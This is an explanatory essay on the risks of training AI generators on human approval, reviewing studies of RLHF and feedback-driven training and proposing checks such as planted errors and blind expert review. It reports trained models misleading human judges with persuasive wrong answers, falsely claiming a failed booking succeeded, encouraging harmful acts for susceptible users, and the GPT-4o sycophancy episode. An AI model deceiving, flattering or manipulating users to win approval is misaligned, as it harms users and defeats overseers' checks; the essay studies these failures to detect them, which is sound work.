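Meta tried predicting users' reactions to its AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model and the signals Meta tried. The same person chooses the output and reads it, so these signals measure satisfaction more than permission to deliver the output.

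| Signal after a response | Used in the final method |
|---|---|
| User continues the conversation within ten minutes | Yes |
| User reacts with a thumbs up | Yes |
| User reacts with a "love" emoji | No |
| User reacts with a thumbs down | No |
| User writes feedback | No |

For each signal, they trained a model to predict its probability from the conversation and the response, much as a developer would estimate *p*. They used the two most consistent predictors, but only to help choose training examples. In this process, called rejection sampling, the system generates several responses to a message, scores them, and keeps the best one if its score is above a threshold. The language model then learns to imitate the kept responses. The main score comes from paid annotators' preferences, and the predicted signals are additional scores in the ranking.

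Nie and colleagues decided against using the signals as rewards in reinforcement learning for four reasons. People often skip the thumbs up after a useful clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Some uses of the product, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive reactions than others, so a model can learn to recognize the type of conversation instead of a good response. Finally, a reaction can reflect the user's mood from earlier messages.

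The type of conversation and the user's earlier mood are the same for every response to a message, so they cancel when the system compares those responses. But a predictor that relies on them has learned little about which response is better. A code-acceptance predictor that can't tell apart two suggestions for the same programmer has the same weakness.

Bias toward long or flattering responses doesn't cancel out, and rejection sampling limits the damage but doesn't remove it. If the system keeps the best of eight responses from one model, no response can be more than eight times as common in the training examples as in the model's output, apart from the effect of the threshold. Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit like this in a single round, because it can keep strengthening whatever scores well.

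The twelfth version was trained too far. A reward model based on user conversations scored it higher than the previous version 70.7% of the time, but one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The researchers now try to keep these win rates below 65% and treat a large gap between the two models' results as a warning.

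Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them. These results reflect the whole process, including new data and image generation. Nie and colleagues don't report a live test with and without the predicted signals, so it's unclear how much the two signals they kept contributed.

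They did test the age of the conversations used as prompts for reinforcement learning. When they trained the same starting model on conversations with the latest version, engagement per active user was 10.6% higher than when they trained it on conversations with earlier versions. Fresh data might also improve an estimate of *p*, since people react to what the current model writes.

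## How training on approval rewards the wrong outputs

A person deciding whether to use a text reacts to both how good it is and how good it looks, and often can't tell the two apart. *Quality* here means whether a text is true, useful and right for the shop. *Appeal* means anything else that makes people choose it, such as enthusiasm, polish or flattery.

If one step of quality and one step of appeal each raise the chance of selection by 10%, the bookseller is equally likely to tick a text that is one step better and a text that only looks one step better. Training on her ticks rewards both changes equally, so the generator makes whichever change is easier.

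The drift penalty sets the price. Making a generator do more of something that already varies a lot between its drafts costs little, while making it do something it almost never does costs a lot. Suppose quality and appeal vary independently across the reference model's drafts, each following a normal distribution. If $s$ is the standard deviation of one of them, the best possible model under the penalty raises its average by

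$$\frac{s^2 c}{\beta},$$

where $c$ is how much one step adds to the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If drafts typically differ by one step in quality and two steps in appeal, appeal rises four times as much as quality. An imbalance in this direction seems likely in advertising, because a language model can easily add excitement to a text but can't find out whether the shop has a sale on.

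With $\log p$ as the reward, $c$ is $\log 1.1$, or about 0.095. If $\beta$ is also 0.095, quality rises by one step and appeal by four. A selection probability of 30% then becomes 30% × 1.1⁵, or 48%. The developer sees acceptance rise by more than half but can't tell from the acceptance rate that four of the five steps were cosmetic.

Multiplying by the outcome adds $\log v$ to this reward. What that does to appeal depends on how the measured outcome responds to it.

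| Effect of one step of quality on the outcome | Effect of one step of appeal on the outcome | Rise in quality | Rise in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome not in the reward | Outcome not in the reward | 1 | 4 |
| +10% | −9% | 2 | 0 |
| +10% | −5% | 2 | 1.8 |
| +10% | None | 2 | 4 |
| +10% | +10% | 2 | 8 |
| None | None | 1 | 4 |

The product stops appeal from rising only if each step reduces the outcome by about as large a share as it adds to selection. If the outcome doesn't depend on appeal, quality improves more than before, but appeal rises just as much. If appeal also attracts clicks, the product is worse than approval alone. A false promise of free delivery can win over the advertiser and the customer, so *p* × *v* rewards it twice. An outcome measure can also miss the harm altogether, because refunds arrive after the measurement ends or because nobody records them. (The gain formula,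 with its fallback value, penalises attractive but inferior texts, though only if the outcome measure shows that they are inferior.)

Whether people can separate an output's quality from its appeal depends partly on how a system asks them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a comparison by Kaur and colleagues of ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5 with ten by doctors. Health professionals rated the model's replies significantly higher for empathy and readability, but found no significant difference in accuracy or relevance. When people score each quality separately, they can evidently rate a reply higher on some without rating it higher on all, but a single tick combines all four judgements.

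### Suggestions that are easy to accept

A programmer who wants seven lines of code is more likely to accept a suggestion of just the first line than one of all seven, because a mistake in any line could spoil the whole suggestion. If each line independently has a 90% chance of being right, the programmer would accept the first line alone 90% of the time and the full suggestion 48% of the time. The full suggestion is still more useful, because it yields an average of 3.3 accepted lines, compared with 0.9 for the first line alone.

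Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a predictor of acceptance would score a shortened solution above the complete one. They trained the predictor on records from GitHub Copilot and applied it to 164 Python problems, each with a written description and a correct solution. They cut each solution after its first token, after its second, and so on, and looked for the cut with the highest predicted acceptance. Because the solutions were correct, the complete version should usually have scored highest.

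When the prompt contained only the description, the favoured lengths were spread almost evenly from very short to complete. When it also contained the first one to three lines of the solution, the favoured length fell within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems and was a single token for at least 40.

Mozannar and colleagues tested ranking and didn't train a generator on the scores. They also point out that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, in which case the predictor could have learned the bias from its data. But the result is easier to believe because GitHub itself found that aiming for acceptance could favour short, simple suggestions.

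An outcome measure works well against this failure. A single-token suggestion adds almost nothing to the number of characters that a programmer keeps, so multiplying acceptance by retained code removes most of its advantage. A rising acceptance rate is a sign of the failure if the total amount of accepted work stays level or falls. In advertising, the equivalent of the single token is a near-copy of the advertiser's own text, which can be detected only by comparing it with the fallback.

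### Errors that nobody looked for

People also approve texts with serious mistakes. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 messages from fictional patients, with an AI-generated draft reply to each. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One overlooked a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

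According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI-generated drafts. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

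Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited a flawed draft without fixing the error. So an edit is not good evidence that someone checked the rest of the text, which is a problem for developers who treat edited outputs as corrected.

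By a rough calculation, filtering on approval would have helped little. Before review, 4 of 18 drafts (22%) were flawed. If the doctors sent all 14 sound drafts and two-thirds of the flawed ones with the error intact, flawed drafts would still make up about 16% of the approved examples. A model trained to imitate those examples would learn from many mistakes.

Better drafts don't necessarily solve this. The researchers suggest that the doctors relaxed because most of the drafts were fine, and cite earlier findings that people become more complacent as an automated system becomes more reliable. Suppose a new model reduces flawed drafts from 20 in 100 to 5, but readers trust it more and miss two-thirds of the errors instead of one-third. The errors that reach patients then fall only from about 7 to 3 per 100 drafts. The selection probability of a flawed draft has doubled, although nothing about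 the draft has changed.

The simulation used 20 doctors and invented patients, so it can't establish how often this happens in a clinic, but the basic finding doesn't depend on the exact rate. An acceptance shows that the person found no reason to refuse, and how much that is worth depends on how hard they looked. A developer can test how hard people look by including drafts with known errors and counting the approvals.

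### More convincing but no more correct

The doctors' drafts came from a fixed model, but a model trained on people's approval can also change in ways that make its errors harder to catch. The classic experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024).

Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers. In one, the models answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers. In the other, they wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on people's general preferences between chatbots and another trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three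 simple tests of their own.

The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that they judged to be correct.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | False approval before training | False approval after training |
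|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. When answering questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence. On programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that people look for. Some wrong programs passed every test a judge wrote, even though training never included those tests.

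The judges made more mistakes on the trained model's work even though they put in at least as much effort. On questions, they used the full three minutes for both models. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. They didn't try a reward that combined correctness with approval, but if a wrong answer has an outcome value of zero, *p* × *v* is also zero, however persuasive the answer is. Appeal would still raise the reward for a correct answer, but this does little harm. The product therefore works well if the outcome is a reliable check of correctness, but most tasks that need a human chooser don't have such a check.

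These were small models from 2023, and newer ones are much more accurate, but later work found a similar effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. More than 80% of the trained model's responses got the highest satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase, and all four kinds became more frequent on a benchmark about marketplace products. Paltering is especially relevant to advertising because it can get past an advertiser who checks only whether each sentence is true.

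When this failure occurs, the approval rate rises faster than accuracy on a set of outputs that experts have checked without a time limit. Reading a few examples isn't enough to detect it, because developers can be misled in the same way. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at identifying flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

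### Winning over the people who are easiest to win over

A generator that can tell choosers apart can go further. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, another language model produced their ratings, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. OPPO later used the same method for its suggestions.

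In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Some users gave good ratings for encouragement and others for sensible advice, and each user's background description hinted at which group they were in. The model learned to encourage the first group and advise the second, even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement.

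An overall average would hardly show this, because if manipulation raised approval among that 2% from half of responses to all of them, the average would rise by only one percentage point. Williams and colleagues also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, and sometimes scored better. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but removed little of the manipulation. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations was more effective, but in some settings the trained model then learned subtler manipulation.

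The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, so the experiment shows what training can find when they exist but not how common they are. They describe one setting, in which users enjoyed the harmful action and then gave higher ratings, as unrealistic. The clues in the background descriptions were also probably easier to read than any in a real account.

A personalised selection probability could create a similar incentive in advertising. If the generator has access to an advertiser's past choices, it can learn which advertisers select outputs without reading them and produce its boldest claims for those advertisers. To detect this, a developer would have to compare quality across groups of advertisers, especially those who approve almost everything, instead of relying on the average.

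### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training on approval can also reward the wrong outputs outside a simulation, as an update to ChatGPT shows. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model update's sycophancy partly to user feedback. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have contributed to the problem. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. User feedback probably amplified the shift towards flattery because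 it sometimes favours agreeable responses. The company doesn't estimate how much of the effect came from the thumbs data.

Adding a second reward can make training increase flattery instead of reducing it. Suppose the main reward subtracts 1 point for each step of flattery and the thumbs reward adds 3. With weights of 80% and 20%, each step loses 0.8 points and gains 0.6, so training reduces flattery. With weights of 70% and 30%, each step loses 0.7 and gains 0.9, so training increases it. The effect reverses when the weight on the thumbs reward passes 25%, and a developer who looked only at the separate rewards would not see how close the weights were to that point.

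Before release, automated evaluations of the new version were positive, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured what training had just increased. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

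In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A person may give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad plan and regret it a month later, when the rating is already in the training data. Multiplying approval by an outcome would help only if the outcome included that regret.

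### When customers thank the assistant for a failure

Simple politeness can take the place of the bad ratings that Williams and colleagues built into their simulation, even without any tendency to manipulation. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulations of up to a year, using small models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each model handled 30 tasks a day and trained at night on those of its own attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge was the true result, the model itself or a separate small model that read the user's reaction.

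In the first environment, an online shop, simulated users knew whether the purchase was right. Models trained on the true result raised their test score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. With one version of the reaction reader, three of five runs fell to between 0 and 3 after one night. Each of those three had learned from between one and three polite refusals. In one case, the model failed to buy a pair of loafers, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reaction reader gave the exchange the highest possible score.

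Kongsilp then built a reader that first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook only 1.0% of refusals and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% before. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to those trained on the true result, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. The cause of the decline is unknown, though these runs had learned from only about two attempts a day. The reader is also less independent than it looks, because its instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers case.

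The second environment was customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Success depended on the final state of a database that the customer couldn't see. One customer asked to cancel all their flights and said everything was perfect, although the agent hadn't completed the task. The reader interpreted such reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger models' overall success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

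Models trained on the true result also declined, from 23% to 13%, so false lessons can't explain the whole decline. The difference was clearest on airline tasks, where the larger models finished at 35% when trained on results and 2% when trained on reactions. There were only three runs of each kind.

A better reader could not have fixed this. Let $x$ be everything the customer can see. If the customer's reaction depends only on $x$, then

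$$P(\text{success} \mid x, \text{thanks}) = P(\text{success} \mid x).$$

A customer's thanks tell us nothing more about the hidden result once we have the conversation. Across different conversations, thanks can still correlate with success if what customers see is a good guide to what happened, but they can also correlate with failure. Before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of successful shop tasks and 6% of failed ones, but after 6% of successful airline tasks and 30% of failed ones. Correct service may have pleased fewer airline customers because some tasks required the agent to refuse a request.

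These rates strongly affect what a filter keeps. If 15% of shop tasks succeed, about 60% of the approved ones are real successes. If 25% of airline tasks succeed, only about 6% of the approved ones are real successes, so training on approval would be much worse than training on attempts picked at random.

The bookseller is in a mixed position, since she knows whether the shop has a sale on but can't see next week's clicks.

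Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later instead of what they say at the time. Someone who politely refuses will have no purchase on record, and a customer whose flights were never cancelled will eventually get in touch again. The study didn't test this, and such signals arrive late, when the model may already have trained on the customer's thanks.

### How past choices narrow what comes next

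Training on approval also narrows the range of outputs. The generator writes more of what people selected, people choose from that smaller range, and their choices become the next training data. A kind of text that disappears early may never return. Suppose that in spring, booksellers see ten texts about gifts and select two. The estimate for gift texts is 20%, so the generator stops writing them. By December, they might select 60% of such texts, but the estimate would stay at 20% because there would be no new gift texts to choose from.

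Narrowing can happen even if people have no preference. Suppose a generator for one bookseller starts with equal shares of two styles that she likes equally. In each round, the developer trains it on 20 selected texts, and it then writes the styles in the proportions found among those 20. By chance, the split might be 12 to 8, and the next round would start from those proportions. On average, the probability that two random texts differ in style is multiplied by 1 − 1/20 each round, so after 30 rounds it falls from 50% to about 11%. With 2,000 selected texts in each round, it would still be about 49%, so the danger is mainly for models that learn from one person or a small group.

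Kongsilp's simulations suggest that correct labels aren't enough to prevent narrowing. When the models learned customer service from the true result, they trained only on successes. About three-quarters of these came from airline tasks, where the models succeeded most often, even though there were more than twice as many shop tasks in training. The larger models' airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while their shop score fell from 11% to 6%. Their score on telephone tasks, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%.

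The tests were small, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as noise, so only the change in the telephone score is large enough to take seriously. That score fell in all six runs that used the true result, by more than ten points in four of them. Multiplying by an outcome wouldn't prevent this drop, because the outcomes were already correct. The model had more successes to learn from where it was already good.

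Filters add to the problem. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a display filter trained on too few kinds of programming could hide useful suggestions, so programmers couldn't accept them and correct the estimate. Similarly, in Kongsilp's 60-day shop test, one model's run collapsed after it learned from a polite refusal on its first night. It stayed at zero until the end, still replaying its bad lessons. It no longer completed purchases, so it produced no good attempts to learn from.

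Overall acceptance can stay high while the generator's output narrows, because people are happy enough with the kinds of text that remain. A developer is more likely to notice the narrowing by comparing how many distinct offers, tones or tasks appear in each version's output.

### Can choosers correct themselves?

People learn from experience, though. An advertiser who gets complaints about a nonexistent discount will probably read the next text more carefully. In the model of quality and appeal, if such experience reduced appeal's effect on selection from 10% a step to 2%, training on approval would raise appeal by about 0.8 steps instead of four.

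Some evidence from practice supports this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that when health systems tried AI-drafted replies with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and almost always needed to edit them before sending. They may have been right to be cautious. A Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations, described in Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, found that drafts often ran too long, left out follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The GPT-4o update didn't last long either. Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI concluded, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong.

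But learning requires seeing the consequences. An advertiser can see a bad click-through rate, but not the customers who felt misled and never came back. The customers in the airline simulation would have had to check their bookings before they could become less grateful. Nor is effort a substitute, given that the judges in the experiment by Wen and colleagues worked slightly harder on the trained model's programs and made more mistakes. (They had only a few minutes for each output, so the experiment doesn't show how much they might have improved over several months.)

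Advertisers can also learn to be careful more slowly than the generator trains on their approvals. Suppose that one false promise in 20 leads to a complaint, and that a bookseller becomes careful after two complaints. She will have approved about 40 false promises by then. If 1,000 booksellers learn the same way, the log will contain about 40,000 approvals that they would no longer give, and the generator will continue to learn from them unless the developer finds and relabels them. New advertisers also join all the time with no experience.

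The generator also changes. A bookseller who has learned to distrust exclamation marks may still trust the same false promise made in a sober tone. If the selection model learns from her new choices, it will score exclamation marks lower, and training will push the generator towards whatever she hasn't yet learned to distrust.

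## Testing whether the weight helps and when to reduce it

A developer can't tell from past records whether weighting by selection would help, because the records come from generators that learned without it. For a tool like Meta's, the most direct test is to randomly assign each advertiser one of three generators: the one already in use, one trained on outcomes alone, or one trained on the weighted reward. Comparing the two new generators shows what the weight adds, and comparing each with the existing one shows whether it is worth releasing.

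The developer should randomise by advertiser, as Jiang and colleagues did, instead of by request. If the same advertiser saw texts from both generators, catching a false promise from one would probably make them read the other's texts more carefully. The two new generators should also start from the same model, train on the same advertisements and end up equally far from the reference model. Multiplying by *p* makes rewards smaller, so with the same drift penalty the weighted generator would change less, and the test would partly compare a lightly trained model with a heavily trained one.

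### Outcome per request

The main measure should be the outcome per request, where a request is any occasion on which an advertiser asks the tool for texts. It includes whatever runs afterwards, even if that is the advertiser's own text. If each advertiser runs one text, the average over $N$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s_i v_i + (1-s_i)\,v_{0,i}\big],$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a selection and 0 otherwise, and the fallback value $v_{0,i}$ is zero if nothing runs. Meta's ten-week test came close to this, because its CTR included advertisements that used none of the model's texts.

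The acceptance rate and the CTR of accepted texts can both rise while the outcome per request falls. Suppose 1,000 requests come in, half from established bookshops whose own texts get a 5% CTR and half from new bookshops whose own texts get 1%. Every advertisement is shown the same number of times.

| | Outcome-only generator | Weighted generator |
|---|---|---|
| Established shops that accept | 0 of 500 | 300 of 500, at a CTR of 4.5% |
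| New shops that accept | 200 of 500, at a CTR of 3% | 0 of 500 |
| Acceptance rate | 20% | 30% |
| CTR of accepted texts | 3% | 4.5% |
| CTR per request | 3.4% | 2.85% |

The weighted generator is 50% better on both of the usual measures, but the shops would average 3% with no tool. The generator replaces good texts with slightly worse ones and doesn't help the shops that needed it. Training on *p* × *v* could plausibly cause this, because the product is highest for shops whose advertisements already do well.

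A tool can also raise both measures by offering only its safest suggestions, so the average has to include requests for which it showed nothing. The developer should record refunds, complaints and early deletions, and run the test long enough for these to occur.

### How large the test has to be

Suppose the developer wants to detect a rise in CTR from 3.1% to 3.3%, about the size of Meta's result. If every showing were independent, the number needed in each group would be roughly

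$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar c\,(1-\bar c)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.032 \times 0.968}{0.002^2} \approx 124{,}000,$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of the two rates and $d$ is the difference between them. The 16 is a rounded value of $2(1.96 + 0.84)^2$. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Showings aren't independent, though, because those from the same advertiser tend to have similar results. Suppose one large advertiser with a CTR of 6% accounts for a fifth of one group's showings, and everyone else averages 3.1%. That group's CTR would be about 3.7%, so randomly assigning that advertiser to the group would change its CTR by more than the difference the developer is looking for.

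The published results from Meta's test allow an estimate of how much this adds. Across advertisers, the variance in CTR was about 8.4 times what chance alone would produce. One of the researchers' methods applies that factor to every advertiser. Their main analysis doesn't assume that the factor is the same for all advertisers, so it allows for large advertisers whose results vary much more.

| Assumption | Standard error of the effect, on a log scale | Showings needed per group |
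|---|---|---|
| All showings are independent | 0.0025 (calculated) | 124,000 |
| Extra variation is the same for every advertiser | 0.0073 | About 1 million |
| Extra variation can differ between advertisers | 0.0299 | About 17.5 million |

By the same calculation, Meta's test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a true rise from 3.1% to 3.3%. An 80% chance would have required about 31,000 advertisers in each group instead of 17,000, and a test with three groups would need more than 90,000 in total. The weight might also add less than training on clicks did, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many advertisers. Few companies could run such a test on clicks, so most developers would have to rely on smaller, more direct checks.

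### Checks to keep running

Even a large test covers only one generator and one group of people over a limited time. To check whether the results still hold, the developer can regularly deliver a small random share of rejected candidates, with the advertisers' consent. If the click rates are 4% for selected texts and 2% for rejected ones in spring, but 3.5% and 3.4% in autumn, the advertisers' choices no longer carry much information about clicks.

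Expert reviewers can look for problems that clicks don't reveal. They should see accepted and rejected texts mixed together, without the CTR or the advertiser's decision. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a review process that other developers could copy. Each day, 12 trained evaluators give each of 400 chats a score out of 100. Three people score each chat blind, using the same form whether a person or the software handled it.

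The rejected texts are necessary because the useful measure is the gap between how often people accept good texts and how often they accept flawed ones. Suppose experts approve 80% of a generator's candidates, and advertisers select 50% of the good texts and 20% of the flawed ones, for an acceptance rate of 44%. A year later, experts still approve 80%, but advertisers select 60% of the good texts and 50% of the flawed ones. Acceptance has risen to 58%, but the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 10, and the flawed share of accepted texts has risen from 9% to 17%.

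The developer can plant errors, such as a wrong price, to test directly how attentively advertisers choose. The system must block the altered texts from delivery and keep them out of the training data, and advertisers should know about the tests. If advertisers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 61% and 79%. Each advertiser will see too few planted errors for the developer to estimate an individual rate, so it has to group similar advertisers. It must also count different kinds of error separately, since someone who always spots a wrong price may miss an exaggerated claim.

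The developer should also compare acceptance with outcomes for each chooser and over time. If a support agent accepts a larger share of drafts while more customers get in touch again, the agent may have stopped reading the drafts. An increase across all agents is harder to interpret, because either the agents or the generator could have changed. To tell which, the developer can keep an old version of the generator running for a small random share of requests. If agents accept more of the old version's drafts than they used to, the agents have changed.

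### How much weight selection deserves

The developer can use the expert reviews to help choose the formula. The developer groups candidates by their estimated *p* and calculates the share of each group that experts approve. All the percentages in the table are invented.

| Experts approve, at *p* = 10% | At *p* = 20% | At *p* = 40% | Suitable use of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80% | Multiply by *p* |
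| 32% | 45% | 64% | Multiply by √*p* |
| 20% | 70% | 70% | Remove texts with a *p* below about 15% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | None |

The idea is to make the weight roughly proportional to the chance that a text is good. If approval rises from $q_1$ to $q_2$ as selection probability rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the exponent in $p^a v$ should be about

$$a = \frac{\log(q_2/q_1)}{\log(p_2/p_1)}.$$

The exponent $a$ is 1 when doubling *p* also doubles approval, and about one half when doubling *p* raises approval from 45% to 64%. If approval falls as *p* rises, the developer should again leave selection out of the reward, because a negative exponent would favour texts that advertisers are unlikely to select. The comparison should use texts from the same slates, because otherwise a high *p* may only mean that a text went to lenient advertisers.

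These rules cover only the quality reason for using selection. Even if approval is the same at every *p*, dropping the weight reduces the number of texts delivered. If the outcome measure captures every harm that matters, the developer can justify using full *p* for the extra deliveries alone, ideally with the gain formula. But if a false promise can persuade both the advertiser to select a text and the reader to click on it, accepting fewer deliveries is probably better.

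Evidence from real operators suggests that full weight will often be too much. Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 suggestions that support operators had rejected over four days. Annotators reviewed samples from each of seven groups, and the researchers scaled up the results to estimate why operators had rejected the suggestions.

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong | 43.2% |
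| The suggestion was acceptable, but the operator preferred something else | 37.2% |
| The model lacked information or couldn't perform the action | 6.9% |
| Other | 12.7% |

Many of the acceptable suggestions failed because an operator wanted softer wording or made an optional check first. Operators accepted 92% of suggestions to transfer a chat but only 51% of suggested messages, where tone and wording matter more. A developer could therefore give selection more weight for one kind of output than for another.

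How a developer uses rejections also matters. When the researchers used DPO on pairs of operators' actions and rejected suggestions, accuracy at predicting operators' actions fell from 76% to 70%. They attribute this partly to some of the rejected suggestions being acceptable. Adding 40,000 of the operators' corrections to the ordinary training examples worked better. Accuracy on the kinds of cases operators had corrected rose from 15% to 26%, with almost no loss elsewhere.

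If a check fails, it makes sense to reduce the weight immediately for the affected group. Before restoring it, the developer needs new evidence and may have to remove old careless approvals from the training data.

### When approval becomes the default

All of these checks depend on a person still deciding on each output. Advertising platforms increasingly ask for permission in advance instead. Google's Performance Max campaigns, which place advertisements across Search, YouTube and other Google services, can write new headlines and descriptions from an advertiser's web page. According to *Asset optimization* (Rijo, 2026), this setting is on by default, and the texts can run without approval. Advertisers can remove a text afterwards or switch the setting off.

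The same setting is off by default for ordinary Search campaigns. However, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads AI Max Is Making More Decisions For You*, campaigns that already used an older text-generation feature began moving to AI Max, a newer set of automated tools, in September 2026, with text generation switched on. Another group of campaigns will follow in February 2027.

Advertisers still have some control before anything runs. They can exclude words or themes, and they can preview up to ten sample texts before opting in, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Text Customization Asset Previews* describes. For images, they can upload up to three examples of the style they want, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Brand Guidelines Add Visual Guidelines*. But approving a sample is a much weaker check than approving each text. If 5% of generated texts contain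 a false claim, a random sample of ten will miss all of them about 60% of the time.

Meta is also automating more of the process, though the extent is less clear. In June 2026, it announced a system for which advertisers would supply only context and guidance (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). The system generates advertisements based on what has worked for the business, then tests them. Only selected advertisers could use it at first. Social Media Today's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* mentions an approval process among the new tools. A "brand memory" feature learns a company's style from its existing advertisements, according to Digiday's *Meta courts agencies with expanded ad tools while AI reshapes the industry*. These reports do not establish that Meta has dropped approval of individual texts.

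Once texts run unless someone removes them, *p* is close to 1 for every text and *p* × *v* is close to *v*, so the weight is no longer needed to account for the chance of delivery. A developer who kept using the old selection probabilities would penalise texts for a selection step that no longer exists.

The quality reason remains, but the records become misleading. Suppose 1,000 generated texts go live, and advertisers view 100 of them and remove 30. In the log, advertisers kept 97% of the texts, although they kept only 70% of those they viewed. To get a useful estimate, the developer has to record which texts people viewed and ignore the rest. Outcome data improve, however, because texts that advertisers would once have rejected now get a measured CTR before anyone removes them.

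Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads 1-Click AI Max Experiment* explains that Google also lets some advertisers split a campaign in half to compare AI Max with their existing setup. This measures results without relying on approval, but a small bookshop won't have the roughly hundred thousand showings per half needed to detect a modest change in CTR. The simplest version of the test also switches on other features, such as matching advertisements to more searches, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the texts.

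### When a model makes the decision

Borovkov and colleagues describe a support system at the company T-Tech that uses operators' past decisions to determine when it can act without an operator. At first, a language model suggests the next step in a case, and the operator accepts or corrects it. A second model, called a critic, learns from those decisions to predict whether an operator would accept a given step, so its score estimates *p*. The system then carries out a step that affects the customer only if the step's score is above a threshold, and otherwise hands the case to an operator. The researchers set the threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the steps that pass, such as 90%.

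They ran three randomized tests, measuring how long operators actively worked per customer. A case that needed no operator counted as zero.

| Automated system compared with | Customers per group | Operator time per customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators working alone | 15,500 | 227 to 139 seconds | −39% |
| An older scripted chatbot with operators | 77,000 | 125 to 105 seconds | −16% |
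| The same system, with an operator confirming the final step | 17,000 | 188 to 150 seconds | −20% |

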